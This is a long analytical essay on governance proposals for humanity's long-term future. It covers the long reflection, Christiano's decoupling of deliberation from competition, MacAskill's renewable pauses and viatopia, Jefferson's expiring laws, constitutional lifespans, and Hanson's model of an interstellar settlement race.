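Ord wants the long reflection to end in a consensus that people a thousand years later would still accept, not a truce that reflects who holds power at the time. But the people alive then will mostly descend from whichever groups grew fastest in the meantime, and will have inherited whichever ideas spread best. A group that had many children, copied its uploaded members or settled new territory would gain a larger say without persuading anyone.

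Small differences in growth can eventually make one group much larger than another, as in the example of Bostrom's tax. If two groups start out equal and one grows faster by one percentage point a year, it ends up about 148 times as large after 500 years. A difference of 0.05 percentage points has the same effect over a reflection of 10,000 years, as does 0.0005 percentage points over a million years. So the longer people reflect, the more precisely somebody has to equalise growth, unless they separate a group's influence from its size.

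The reflection therefore needs some restraint on competition before people have reached any conclusions. Whoever designs that restraint has to decide, for example, whether a thousand copies of one upload get a thousand votes, and whether a religion may send out missionaries. These are the kind of moral questions that the reflection is meant to give people a few centuries to answer.

### Decoupling deliberation from competition

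Christiano suggested in 2021 that people could protect their thinking without stopping competition, by arranging things so that competition does not affect the result of deliberation. He calls this decoupling. Deliberation here means working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. It turns people into whoever can win, and pushes them to adopt the ideologies that spread most easily.

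A pause is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. Christiano doesn't rule out a pause but thinks it would be hard to achieve, because it would have to stop war and also any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He looks for a stopgap that could work sooner.

Christiano's stopgap is to have AI systems compete on people's behalf. Alice and Bob, who want different things, each have AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob live recognisably human lives and think about what they want. They lose nothing by staying out of the competition, because their own contribution to it would soon be negligible. When Alice has a clearer sense of what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gathered. Christiano hopes that many people alive today could live this way, changing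 at a pace they can handle while the technology around them advances very fast.

This works only where the strategy-stealing assumption holds. If Alice can compete only by building systems that seek power for themselves, her AI will eventually compete with her too. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that even an AI that faithfully serves Alice will meet strange situations in which it can't tell what she would want. It must then ask her, which draws her back into the competition.

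Christiano is most worried about persuasion, because it is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to hear from Bob, who has had other experiences and may have better arguments. But that gives Bob a motive to mislead her, and gives each of them a motive to become smarter faster so they can manipulate the other. They could deliberate separately for a very long time, but either might turn hostile while they were apart, and they would learn nothing from each other. They could agree not to manipulate each other, if they could define manipulation. Christiano expects this to be messy and has no clean solution.

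Timing is a further difficulty. Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat the loser well while neither knows who will end up stronger. But if they talk at a comfortable human pace while their AIs compete at full speed, the winner may be clear before they have agreed on anything, and would then no longer have the same reason to promise. Christiano suggests that they quickly make a minimal agreement to stay ignorant of the result until they have negotiated a fuller one, though he admits that this is pretty weird.

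If decoupling works perfectly, nobody loses influence by thinking badly. Someone who never considers the future seriously keeps their share of it, and so does a community that has reasoned its way to insane conclusions. Christiano is sometimes grateful that competition will probably make certain dysfunctional habits obsolete, and he finds it a bit scary to rely on people snapping out of them instead.

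Wei Dai, who had earlier questioned the strategy-stealing assumption, thinks this danger is much larger. He suggests that deliberation may have gone as well as it has only because of competition. He says the intellectual norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. People also hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence, and such beliefs can drift like clothing fashions. Dai expects bad deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid will destroy about 10%, and that harder ones will destroy another 10%. He thinks competitive pressure might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second.

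Neither has much evidence. Dai can point to recent backsliding in public debate, but not to any that has proved permanent. Their disagreement matters because Dai's view undermines the long reflection as well as decoupling. *The Long (Self-)Correction* takes a similarly gloomy view of human abilities: people are bad at philosophy and poor at judging how bad they are. It proposes a long process for repairing these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technology, and grants that it may fail.

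Decoupling also doesn't remove the need for a pause, at least not for long. Biological humans think slowly, and a civilisation with mature technology might be able to launch fast spacecraft before they had finished deliberating. When another commenter raised this, Christiano said he expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space. He had imagined at least ten years for human deliberation, possibly a generation, but conceded that even this might not be realistic. His best guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that people would first quickly agree not to penalise anyone who decided slowly. That agreement would itself restrain competition, and someone would have to enforce it.

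### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, thinks that this enforcement would take over society. Many small choices are correlated, because people copy one another and respond to the same conditions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. Nobody decides to make most of these changes, so a regime that wanted to prevent them would have to control much of ordinary life for centuries, not just a few dangerous laboratories. Hanson thinks such a regime should be called a world government.

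Ord is also wary of world government, which he fears could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guesses that humanity needs only the bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson argues that the minimum needed to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would fall far short of preventing irreversible social change.

Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end, and if it didn't, it would itself be a lock-in. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why a society that could sustain a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

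Requiring consensus to end the reflection is meant to prevent a premature decision, but it also lets a small group veto ending it. A simple majority could end the reflection more easily, but it could also do so too early, such as in the second year, if an irreversible project looked profitable. Pauses that expire unless renewed would put the burden on those who want to continue.

Some people who debated Hanson's post online agreed that a long reflection sounded dystopian but thought the alternatives were worse, since AI might destroy humanity or economic pressure might transform uploaded minds beyond recognition. One added that Hanson exaggerates how strange a static world would be, because most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries and many people still resist change. That makes a long reflection look easier to sustain, but it also makes Hanson's fear that it would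 never end more plausible.

Another participant argued that the disagreement is about values, not means. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploaded minds, and critics find little in that world that people now care about. If he is content with such a future, he would see little point in making large sacrifices to avoid it. Hanson replied that the world he describes contains a great deal of what he values, probably more than today's world does. He would prefer that world, unconstrained, to an eternal reflection.

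The charge explains some of Hanson's lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't answer his main argument, because whether a ban on irreversible change would need a world government doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of uploads. He also said he had no great confidence that the constraints people chose after reflecting would improve later ages, which is a doubt about means.

A better reply is that Hanson attacks a stricter proposal than Ord's. Ord's would ban only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, not those that are merely difficult to reverse. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that with enough effort and resources, nothing except total extinction is clearly irreversible. He is right that there is no sharp line, but laws often have to draw lines across a continuum. Recalling a spacecraft that is leaving the solar system at close to the speed of light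 is much harder than reversing a change in working hours.

Another objection was that a reflection lasting several centuries would come too late to help with advanced AI and perhaps uploads, which seem likely to arrive within a century or two. The EA Forum entry makes a related objection, that reaching safety may already require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and space. In that case, people would have to answer many of the reflection's questions before it could begin. Ord partly allows for this, saying that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until safety is reached.

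Lukas Gloor, whose work MichaelA also quotes, argues that the long reflection helps most when careful and open-minded altruists control the future, but that it is least needed then because they will already have averted most of the worst outcomes. Gloor is mainly concerned with preventing suffering, and he expects most of it to come from things going wrong by accident when no such people are in charge.

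### Ordinary growth and the superintelligent shortcut

Goldstein and Salib reach a conclusion close to Hanson's from economics. Liberal societies grow, and growth changes everything else. At 3% a year, output after 200 years is

1.03^200 ≈ 369

times what it was, a figure they give as roughly 360. A 200-year reflection that was meant to prepare for radical change would therefore have to block radical change first, and that means blocking even modest growth. For output merely to double in that time, growth would have to stay below about 0.35% a year.

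This is a strong objection to a reflection that comes before all great change. It is weaker against Ord's version, in which life and progress mostly continue, because a much richer world might still not have decided what to do with the galaxies. It is also weaker than it first appears against the very long versions. Growth of 3% for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10^128, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must slow almost to nothing during such a period whether or not anyone is reflecting. The first few centuries of growth would still transform the people meant to do the reflecting.

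Goldstein and Salib offer a friendlier reading, on which liberal societies have been in a long reflection for centuries because voters, writers and consumers keep revising their ideas of what is worth having. A Prospect review of MacAskill's book similarly recommends a society that prizes moral exploration and lets opinions compete, without committing entirely to one morality. Goldstein and Salib then ask what new process the long reflection proposal would add. The obvious answer is a worldwide rule that certain acts must wait, which existing liberal institutions lack.

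Superintelligent AI might remove the problem by making the reflection very short. Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. *For A Deep Reflection* makes the milder forecast that AI-assisted reflection could at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. At 3% annual growth, output would rise only about 16% in five years. But AI that could speed up philosophy this much would probably speed up industry and weapons research too, so those five years might contain centuries' worth of change. Society would gain time only if it used the AI for reflection first and held back its other uses.

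If the system reaches conclusions very different from what most people believe, society could force people to obey them, or the system could only propose them. Forcing people would be illiberal. It would also share a problem with coherent extrapolated volition, because people who cannot follow the reasoning cannot tell whether a conclusion is wise or the result of a fault in the system. If the system only proposes its conclusions, it has to argue for them in public, and Goldstein and Salib suspect that it might persuade few people of its more idiosyncratic ideals and so make little difference.

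The second option is better than they suggest. An AI adviser can be useful without converting anyone to a new ideal, by finding a contradiction in a plan or predicting that its supporters will regret it. People could also agree in advance to delay a plan if the AI gave a clear warning, which would give it some influence but no power to command. This would fit MacAskill's preference for leaving decisions to people. The agreement would not stop a group that ignored the warning.

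Quick reflection also leaves little opportunity to test conclusions. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that any step in a long argument may be wrong, so people who reason for too long without trying anything in practice are likely to make a serious mistake. If an argument has 200 steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%. The reader would prefer to reflect while expanding. Experience gained that way might correct some errors, but not for those who had already settled on the wrong basis.

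### Making only a few acts wait

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that he didn't mean the long reflection as an exact proposal. A modest version would delay only a short list of acts, such as settling other star systems or building superintelligence. Even Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence. Ord prefers this to a pause because a pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium lasts until somebody makes a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it. He argues that rival powers could verify such a deal, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left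 the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments might similarly destroy matching numbers of computer chips.

Ord also expects moral norms to help restrain competition. Intellectuals a century ago would have assumed that if people could breed genetically superior humans, they would. Today hardly anyone tries to clone or genetically enhance people, and Ord thinks this is mainly because researchers don't want to, rather than because inspectors watch every laboratory. A norm like this works without a world government. But cloning a person gives a company or an army little advantage, while advanced AI could give them a great deal, so a norm restraining AI would have to withstand far more pressure.

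Private benefits make some acts much harder to delay than others. A participant in the debate over Hanson's post argued that a society could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid anything that let people live past 120 until philosophers had considered the matter for a thousand years. The same applies to some of the genetic improvements that Ord would like to postpone. Interstellar settlement is easier to delay, because it is expensive and offers little to the people who pay for it.

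A ban on space settlement can still end up restricting other activities. A reviewer of *What We Owe the Future* points out that nobody knows how small a self-replicating space probe could be, so regulators might have to treat anything that looked like space travel as strictly as the United States treats nuclear power. The reviewer mentions a very different model, the Amish, who manage something vaguely like a long reflection with hardly any central government. But they have slowed their own progress dramatically, and they cannot make their neighbours wait.

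Growth would also make the ban harder to enforce. Suppose launching a probe to another star costs a tenth of world output today, and the cost never falls. After 200 years of growth at 3%, the same launch would cost about 0.03% of world output, which a small country or a large company might afford. A restricted reflection doesn't have to stop growth, contrary to what Goldstein and Salib fear, but it does need inspectors whose reach grows with the economy, because a single missed launch could defeat the ban.

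Ord thinks that a long moratorium could become normal and therefore easier to maintain. Hanson fears the same process, because people who are used to waiting may never agree to stop. This would matter less if the moratorium forbade only a short list of things. A civilisation that stayed in the solar system for too long would lose a good deal, but its members could still change their minds and their institutions, and a later generation could still leave.

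The short list cannot keep the reflection fair. Groups could still multiply, grow rich and spread their views on Earth. The rules could give every existing community a fixed say in the final decision, however much it grew, which would reduce the reward for expanding. But this would preserve today's balance of power for centuries, and a group that had become 148 times as large as its neighbour would be in a good position to change the rule. Ideas would also go on competing within each community. Even if the ban kept the galaxies untouched, competition on Earth could change people's values before the final decision.

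## Short renewable pauses and temporary constitutions

The long reflection asks people to accept centuries of restraint in advance. MacAskill (2025), one of the philosophers who proposed it, has since suggested starting much smaller. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the leading country pauses work on its most capable systems for a month. By the end of that month, the people in charge may decide they need another, and then perhaps several more.

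His other example is a constitutional convention. Once aligned AI can match human abilities, the leading country invites representatives from every country and gives them a month to write a constitution. It covers issues such as who may use resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If the delegates need longer, they can adopt a one-year constitution and then renegotiate it.

MacAskill thinks a one-month pause is far more feasible than one lasting several decades. Governments would also make each later decision knowing more about the situation, and with better AI advice than anyone has today. The process might take only months, or it might take thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves. He hopes that reflection will lead to more reflection, because decision-makers who think a little harder may see how much they have yet to work out.

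A country acting alone can keep renewing a pause only while it has a lead. If it is six months ahead and its rivals carry on at the same speed, a six-month pause uses up the lead. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill grants that a rival might race ahead while the other side slowed down. A bigger lead would allow a longer pause, but he warns that plans relying on a single leader could leave one extremely powerful body in charge and make autocracy more likely.

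### The aim of the pauses

MacAskill wants these steps to lead to viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a halfway stage from which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He thinks that designing a perfect society is hopeless, since most past utopias now look dreadful. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, because it gives no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take, but MacAskill no longer assumes that it must last long.

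Five of the conditions MacAskill lists would help a society whatever it wanted: material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and enough coordination to avoid war and other negative-sum competition. Five more would help it choose well. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win over time, and decision procedures should give people as much as possible of what they value. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

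The last condition is in tension with the one about keeping futures open, and the list doesn't settle how much of either a society should give up. The only kind of competition it names is negative-sum, and it doesn't specify who would contain locust-like agents, which have no interest in a truce.

Short limits have an advantage over long ones because the people who vote on a renewal are nearly the same people, with nearly the same values, as those who voted before. If one group grows two percentage points a year faster than another, the ratio between them shifts by only about 2% in a year. These shifts add up over many renewals, however, and uploads that copied themselves every few days could transform an electorate within a month.

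A reader of the essay asked whether a society should ever leave viatopia, since it might commit itself to a grand vision that only seemed excellent. The reader would prefer the society to treat every answer as provisional, even eons from now. MacAskill's definition of viatopia allows this but doesn't require it.

### How ten years in power can become forty

Rulers can also extend their power in stages. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can at first secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to find a way to stay for another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity". Nobody needs a plan for permanent rule at the start, or the technology for it, so the point of no return could come well before anyone knows how to make a regime last forever. He thinks somebody could probably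 reach escape velocity today.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the rulers have a 95% chance of surviving each period and that each period is twice as long as the one before. Ten periods then cover

10 × (2^10 − 1) = 10,230 years

and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If every period lasted only ten years, the same stretch of time would contain 1,023 of them, and the chance of survival would be practically zero. The rulers last because they face so few dangerous moments for each century in power. To last indefinitely, they would also have to reduce the risk in each period.

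The same arithmetic applies to a pause. If each vote to renew a one-month pause has a 90% chance of passing, the pause has about a 31% chance of lasting a year (0.9^11) and almost no chance of lasting ten years. If each extension is twice as long as the last, seven periods cover 127 months, so the pause has to survive only six votes and has about a 53% chance of lasting that long. Doubling the extensions makes a long reflection much more achievable by giving people fewer chances to end it.

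Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that the two processes involve different motives. The rulers want the same thing throughout, and power gives them more means to get it. Participants in a pause may change their minds, so it is less clear why one extension should lead to another. The proposal seems to assume that more reflection is a good idea and that reflecting helps people see this. If Watts is right, the harmful process is more reliable. Nearly every ruler wants to stay in power, but a government that has paused its AI research may decide in the third week that its rivals are catching up.

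Watts also observed that a month-long convention followed by a year-long constitution could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in. MacAskill himself warns that a minimal set of norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. People therefore can't tell from the length of the steps whether the world is avoiding lock-in or sliding into it.

### Who gets to renew

A better test is whether the people deciding on an extension benefit from it. MacAskill leaves extending the pause to "the relevant decision-makers", presumably the government of the leading country in his example. If that government persuaded or forced other countries to pause too, each renewal would also preserve its lead. Its leaders might sincerely believe that the world needed more time, but neither they nor anyone else could easily tell how much their own position had influenced that belief.

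An expiry date does little to limit a power when the person who holds it can also renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, so ending one may take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

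This renewal has not kept any president in office. The emergency mainly supports economic sanctions, and the presidents who renewed it still faced elections and term limits. So a measure can become nearly permanent without entrenching the people who renew it, as long as others can still remove them.

Egypt had much weaker protection. The government declared a state of emergency in October 1981, after gunmen assassinated President Anwar Sadat, and a parliament dominated by the ruling party kept extending it. The emergency lasted until 2012, longer than the presidency of Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak. It let the authorities hold people without charge and restrict public meetings, which weakened the people most likely to oppose the next extension. Parliament's formal right to refuse offered little protection because voters could not easily replace its members.

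A pause on AI development would be much narrower than Egypt's emergency, and it doesn't require censorship or detention. But enforcing it might require inspections and secrecy, and officials could use either against critics. MacAskill counts better advice from AI as a benefit of deciding later, but relying on that advice adds a less familiar danger. If one government controls the systems that advise everybody, it can influence both the case for renewal and the public's ability to judge that case. Opponents would need their own advisers and enough information to check whether the reasons for the last extension had proved sound.

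They would also need some power to refuse renewal. If every country at the convention had a veto, any one of them could end the year-long constitution at the first renewal. If none could refuse or leave, the majority could extend it indefinitely. One compromise would be to require a larger majority for each extension. The hundredth renewal would then need much broader support than the first, whereas rulers who grow more secure with time need less.

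### Jefferson's nineteen years

Forethought also published MacAskill's suggestion that major new laws and institutions should expire unless reauthorised. He cites a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, in which Jefferson made this argument, starting from public debt. Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to spend money and leave the next to pay.

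To find out how long a generation's authority lasts, Jefferson took a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 348,417 members over 21, and half of them would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be dead, and he considered enforcing it any longer "an act of force, and not of right".

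The figure depends on how fast people die and are replaced. If nobody aged, the founders of a constitution might remain a majority for centuries, and Jefferson's rule would keep their constitution in force for most of that time. If a population of uploads doubled in a week, it would have a new majority by the end of that week. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would at least keep pace with minds that think faster than humans.

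Jefferson expected people to object that each generation can simply repeal the laws it dislikes. He replied that repealing a law is much harder than letting it expire, because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribes corrupt them, and every proposal has to get past various checks. A majority may therefore want a law gone and still fail to repeal it.

In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison argued that the obstacles that can stop a majority from repealing a bad law can also stop it from renewing a good one. Most property rights would vanish on the expiry date unless legislators acted in time, and he foresaw violent struggles between those who wanted to restore the old rights and those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewd. Regularly rewriting the constitution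 might also create factions or leave a country without a government for a while. Madison preferred to treat people as consenting to existing laws unless they explicitly objected.

Neither man removes the obstacles, so someone has to decide who should win when people can't agree. Deadlock favours supporters of a permanent law and opponents of an expiring one. Expiry is therefore a good safeguard for emergency powers, but it is riskier for a pause on AI, since a determined minority could restart the race by blocking the vote. A temporary constitution might work best if its special powers lapsed while its voting rules and basic rights stayed in force until a replacement was ready. In an 1816 letter to Kercheval, Jefferson proposed something closer to this, a constitution that provides for its own revision at stated periods.

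### How long constitutions really last

In practice, constitutions last about as long as Jefferson wanted. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82. The paper estimated that more than half of constitutions do not reach the age of twenty. The conclusion to the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, put their life expectancy at nineteen years, the same as Jefferson's number.

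But Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of these constitutions to leaders who wanted to exceed their constitutional limits, often during a crisis, rather than to review by a new generation. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another that gave him more power and more time in office. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela also oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. If a whole constitution expired on a set date, an ambitious ruler could use the occasion to do the same.

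A new constitution doesn't necessarily change how a country is governed, either. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 since 1844, under what the same study describes as consistently authoritarian rule. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy under the constitution adopted in 1980 during Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, though with substantial amendments. How often a society rewrites its constitution is therefore a poor measure of how free it is to change course.

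Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) raised a more specific problem for the one-year constitution in an early draft of their research. Citizens can restrain a ruler only if enough of them act together, which requires them to agree on what counts as breaking the rules. People need time to learn a constitution and become attached to it, and one that lasts a year might expire before most people knew what it said. Frequent changes also let politicians redesign institutions for their own short-term benefit.

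The evidence doesn't show that lasting longer makes a constitution work better. Countries with longer-lasting constitutions tend to be richer and more democratic, but wealth and democracy may be what makes those constitutions last. The research also found suggestive evidence that replacing constitutions periodically has some benefits, and that constitutions last longer when the public helps write them and when they are easier to amend. If MacAskill's delegates wrote a series of temporary constitutions, they could apply these findings by keeping the basic rules the same from one to the next and changing only the rules on unsettled questions, such as who owns the asteroids.

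MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. These countries could accept an arrangement they disliked because they expected a chance to change it.

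The same expectation could work against a pause. A commenter called OscarD, who likes the proposal, worried that people who favour rapid technological progress would see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. They would be right, since MacAskill recommends the short pause partly because it might become a long one. OscarD didn't think supporters should hide this. Supporters could instead offer a fixed limit, such as a year in total, after which the pause would end regardless of any vote. That might win over some opponents, but it would give up the open-ended extension that the proposal relies on.

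### Does viatopia favour a coup?

Goldstein and Salib object to the aim itself. They point out that viatopia has a threshold, and they worry about what people might do to cross it. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. This has a 20% chance of working, and success would produce a society with 50% of the greatest possible value. Alternatively, society could keep markets and democracy and be certain of 45%. If a failed seizure of power is worth nothing, the illiberal plan has an expected value of

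0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0% = 10%

which is far below 45%. Yet it is the only plan with any chance of reaching the threshold, and Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which one MacAskill would have to recommend.

He defines a viatopia exactly in a note to the newsletter version of his essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* It is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Because the definition uses expected value, it accounts for the chance that the plan fails. A society about to attempt the seizure of power is at 10% and the liberal society is at 45%, so the liberal one is much closer to being a viatopia.

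The illiberal plan is better only if people also adopt the rule that they should maximise the chance of *ever* reaching a viatopia. The definition contains no such rule, although MacAskill calls viatopia a "north star", which might encourage one. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise a similar rule, Bostrom's advice to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, because it assumes that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. Somebody who rejects that assumption has no reason to give up a certain 45% for a one in five chance of 50%.

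Goldstein and Salib also measure their percentages against the best physically possible outcome, which may be well above the best feasible one. If the best feasible outcome has at most 90% of the physical maximum, a society certain of 45% of that maximum already has at least half the value of the best feasible outcome, so it would be a viatopia without any coup. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so people who think a dictator's seizure of power spoils whatever follows can say that no future after a coup is near-best. This argument protects democracy only for people who hold that moral view.

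The example depends much more on the 45% than on the threshold. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that his own view is close to expecting less than 10% of the best feasible value if humanity survives. If the liberal plan offered 8%, on the same scale as the other figures, the illiberal plan's 10% would win by Goldstein and Salib's own standard too, since they favour whichever institutions produce the most value on average.

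The example assigns failure a value of zero, but the plotters would need to know its actual value before acting on such a comparison. If a failed seizure of power left a cruel regime worth −5%, the plan's expected value would fall to 6%. The plotters would also be judging their own morals and their own chance of success, and a small error in either could reverse the result. MacAskill's proposals for keeping humanity's options open, by contrast, begin with preventing autocracy.

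## Agreements among several powers

A country that pauses its AI research on its own loses ground to rivals that continue. If all the leading powers accepted the same limits, none of them would fall behind, and none would have to rule the others. Their gain would depend on how much they would otherwise waste by competing. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models an extreme case, a race between colonists spreading from star to star.

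### The race to the next star

In Hanson's model, each colony gathers resources for a while and then launches "seeds", spacecraft that try to found new colonies further out. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists differ in what they want and are free to act on it. In simplified form, the number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

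*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is what the colony can spend on seeds, *C* is the cost of each one, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to arrive.

If *G* is above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists can leave sooner and still keep their line going. Suppose, for illustration, that a colony's resources double every century and that colonists who stay for 1,000 years can launch enough seeds for four to survive. Colonists who leave after 800 years have a quarter of the resources, so about one seed survives. Their line barely multiplies, but it gains 200 years on the others at every stop and is eventually the only one at the front. Faster lines keep replacing slower ones until *G* falls to 1 at the front, where each colony, however rich it grows, gets only one seed through on average.

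An agreement on who owns which stars would remove the reason to hurry. Suppose a colony at the front of the colonization wave launches 1,000 seeds so that one survives. If slower flight let one seed in ten survive, the colony could launch ten and spend the other 99% of its budget on living well. It could also stay put. In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind rush to catch up, and the race may leave vast resources unused behind the wave, in addition to those it burns.

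The size of the saving depends on how far colonists travel in each jump. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that Hanson assumes short jumps, which allow many generations of selection. If colonists could send probes very long distances using limited resources, there would be few generations and less pressure to use up every available resource.

Any agreement would probably have to come before colony ships launch, because property rights are hard to enforce against a spacecraft travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. In a 2008 paper, Hanson wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His earlier model gives some hope that this era will be long. In two cases he analysed, colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave the solar system until growth at home had slowed,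 so the powers would still share the solar system while they negotiated.

Such agreements would also need nearly everyone to comply. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who expected civilisations that survived their own weapons to have learned mutual respect, and so to be unlikely to conquer the galaxy. Sagan and Newman added that this restraint must extend, with great precision, to every state and every individual. In Hanson's model, a few colonists who don't comply are enough to take over the colonisation front.

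### Why powers that want a deal may not get one

Participants in a race may fail to stop even when it hurts all of them. Assadi explains why using the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

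Hidden information can eliminate that range. If each state has secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 65%, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. They could compare arsenals, but this may be dangerous. For example, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the evidence might help an enemy destroy them.

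Assadi suggests that states might eventually use cryptography to disclose only what a bargain requires. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A leader's resolve is harder to prove, but reliable lie detectors would make it easier, as would handing decisions to AI systems whose intentions others could inspect. However, Assadi thinks technology may improve deception just as much, so he considers it too early to be very confident that it will lead to more transparency than deception.

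Even two states that know everything about each other may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose they agree to split the territory 60–40, and the extra land raises the stronger state's chance of winning a later war to 80%. The weaker state could then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so the stronger state could demand nearly everything. If the weaker state foresees this, it has reason to fight now, when it can still expect 30.

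Deposits are one remedy. Jon Hovi and colleagues, whom Assadi cites, proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty hand over large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. This works if the deposit is worth more than what a country would gain by cheating. That is plausible for an emissions quota, but much less so for a lead in superintelligence or a claim to most of the galaxy.

Rivals might instead jointly build "treaty bots," machines that enforce a deal without further orders from anyone. But each side would have to trust a machine that its adversary had helped to build. Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which rewards harmless-looking code that does something malicious, had to write a program to verify nuclear disarmament. The program was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The winning entry let an object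 with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a state could have dismantled fakes and kept its weapons.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because a system built like today's neural networks may understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains.

He also considers whether the parties' goals might become more similar. Rich people usually gain less from an extra dollar than poor people do, so as everyone grows richer, they may prefer a safe share to a gamble on taking everything. Some moral disagreements may turn out to be about facts that better social science could settle. If there are moral truths, people may converge on them, and even if there are none, careful reflection might lead different people to the same views. Each of these could fail. Future minds may not share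 the modern human psychology that makes extra wealth matter less, and different ways of reflecting may give different answers. The argument from wealth is also weakest for the most ambitious parties. A comfortable life takes limited resources, but someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people, or to burn them, would always gain from having more.

### A rival that likes the race

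These aids help parties that want to stop but can't trust one another. The agents Carlsmith calls locusts value growth and consumption for their own sake and don't want to stop. Carlsmith compares them to a leopard, which nobody should try to win over by cooperating.

Force can still produce a settlement of sorts, since a weak group of locusts might accept a small territory to avoid being wiped out. But they would use that territory to grow, so no one could rely on their promise to stay inside it once they were strong enough to leave. They also enjoy building weapons, according to Carlsmith, so the other side can't appeal to a shared interest in ending the arms race. A locust colony with a thousandth of its neighbours' resources would catch up in about ten doublings if the neighbours' resources didn't grow. The neighbours would therefore have to notice it early and stay much stronger for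 as long as it existed. Each of them would prefer to leave this work to the others, so they would need a working agreement among themselves before they could contain the colony.

### Allowing everything except locusts

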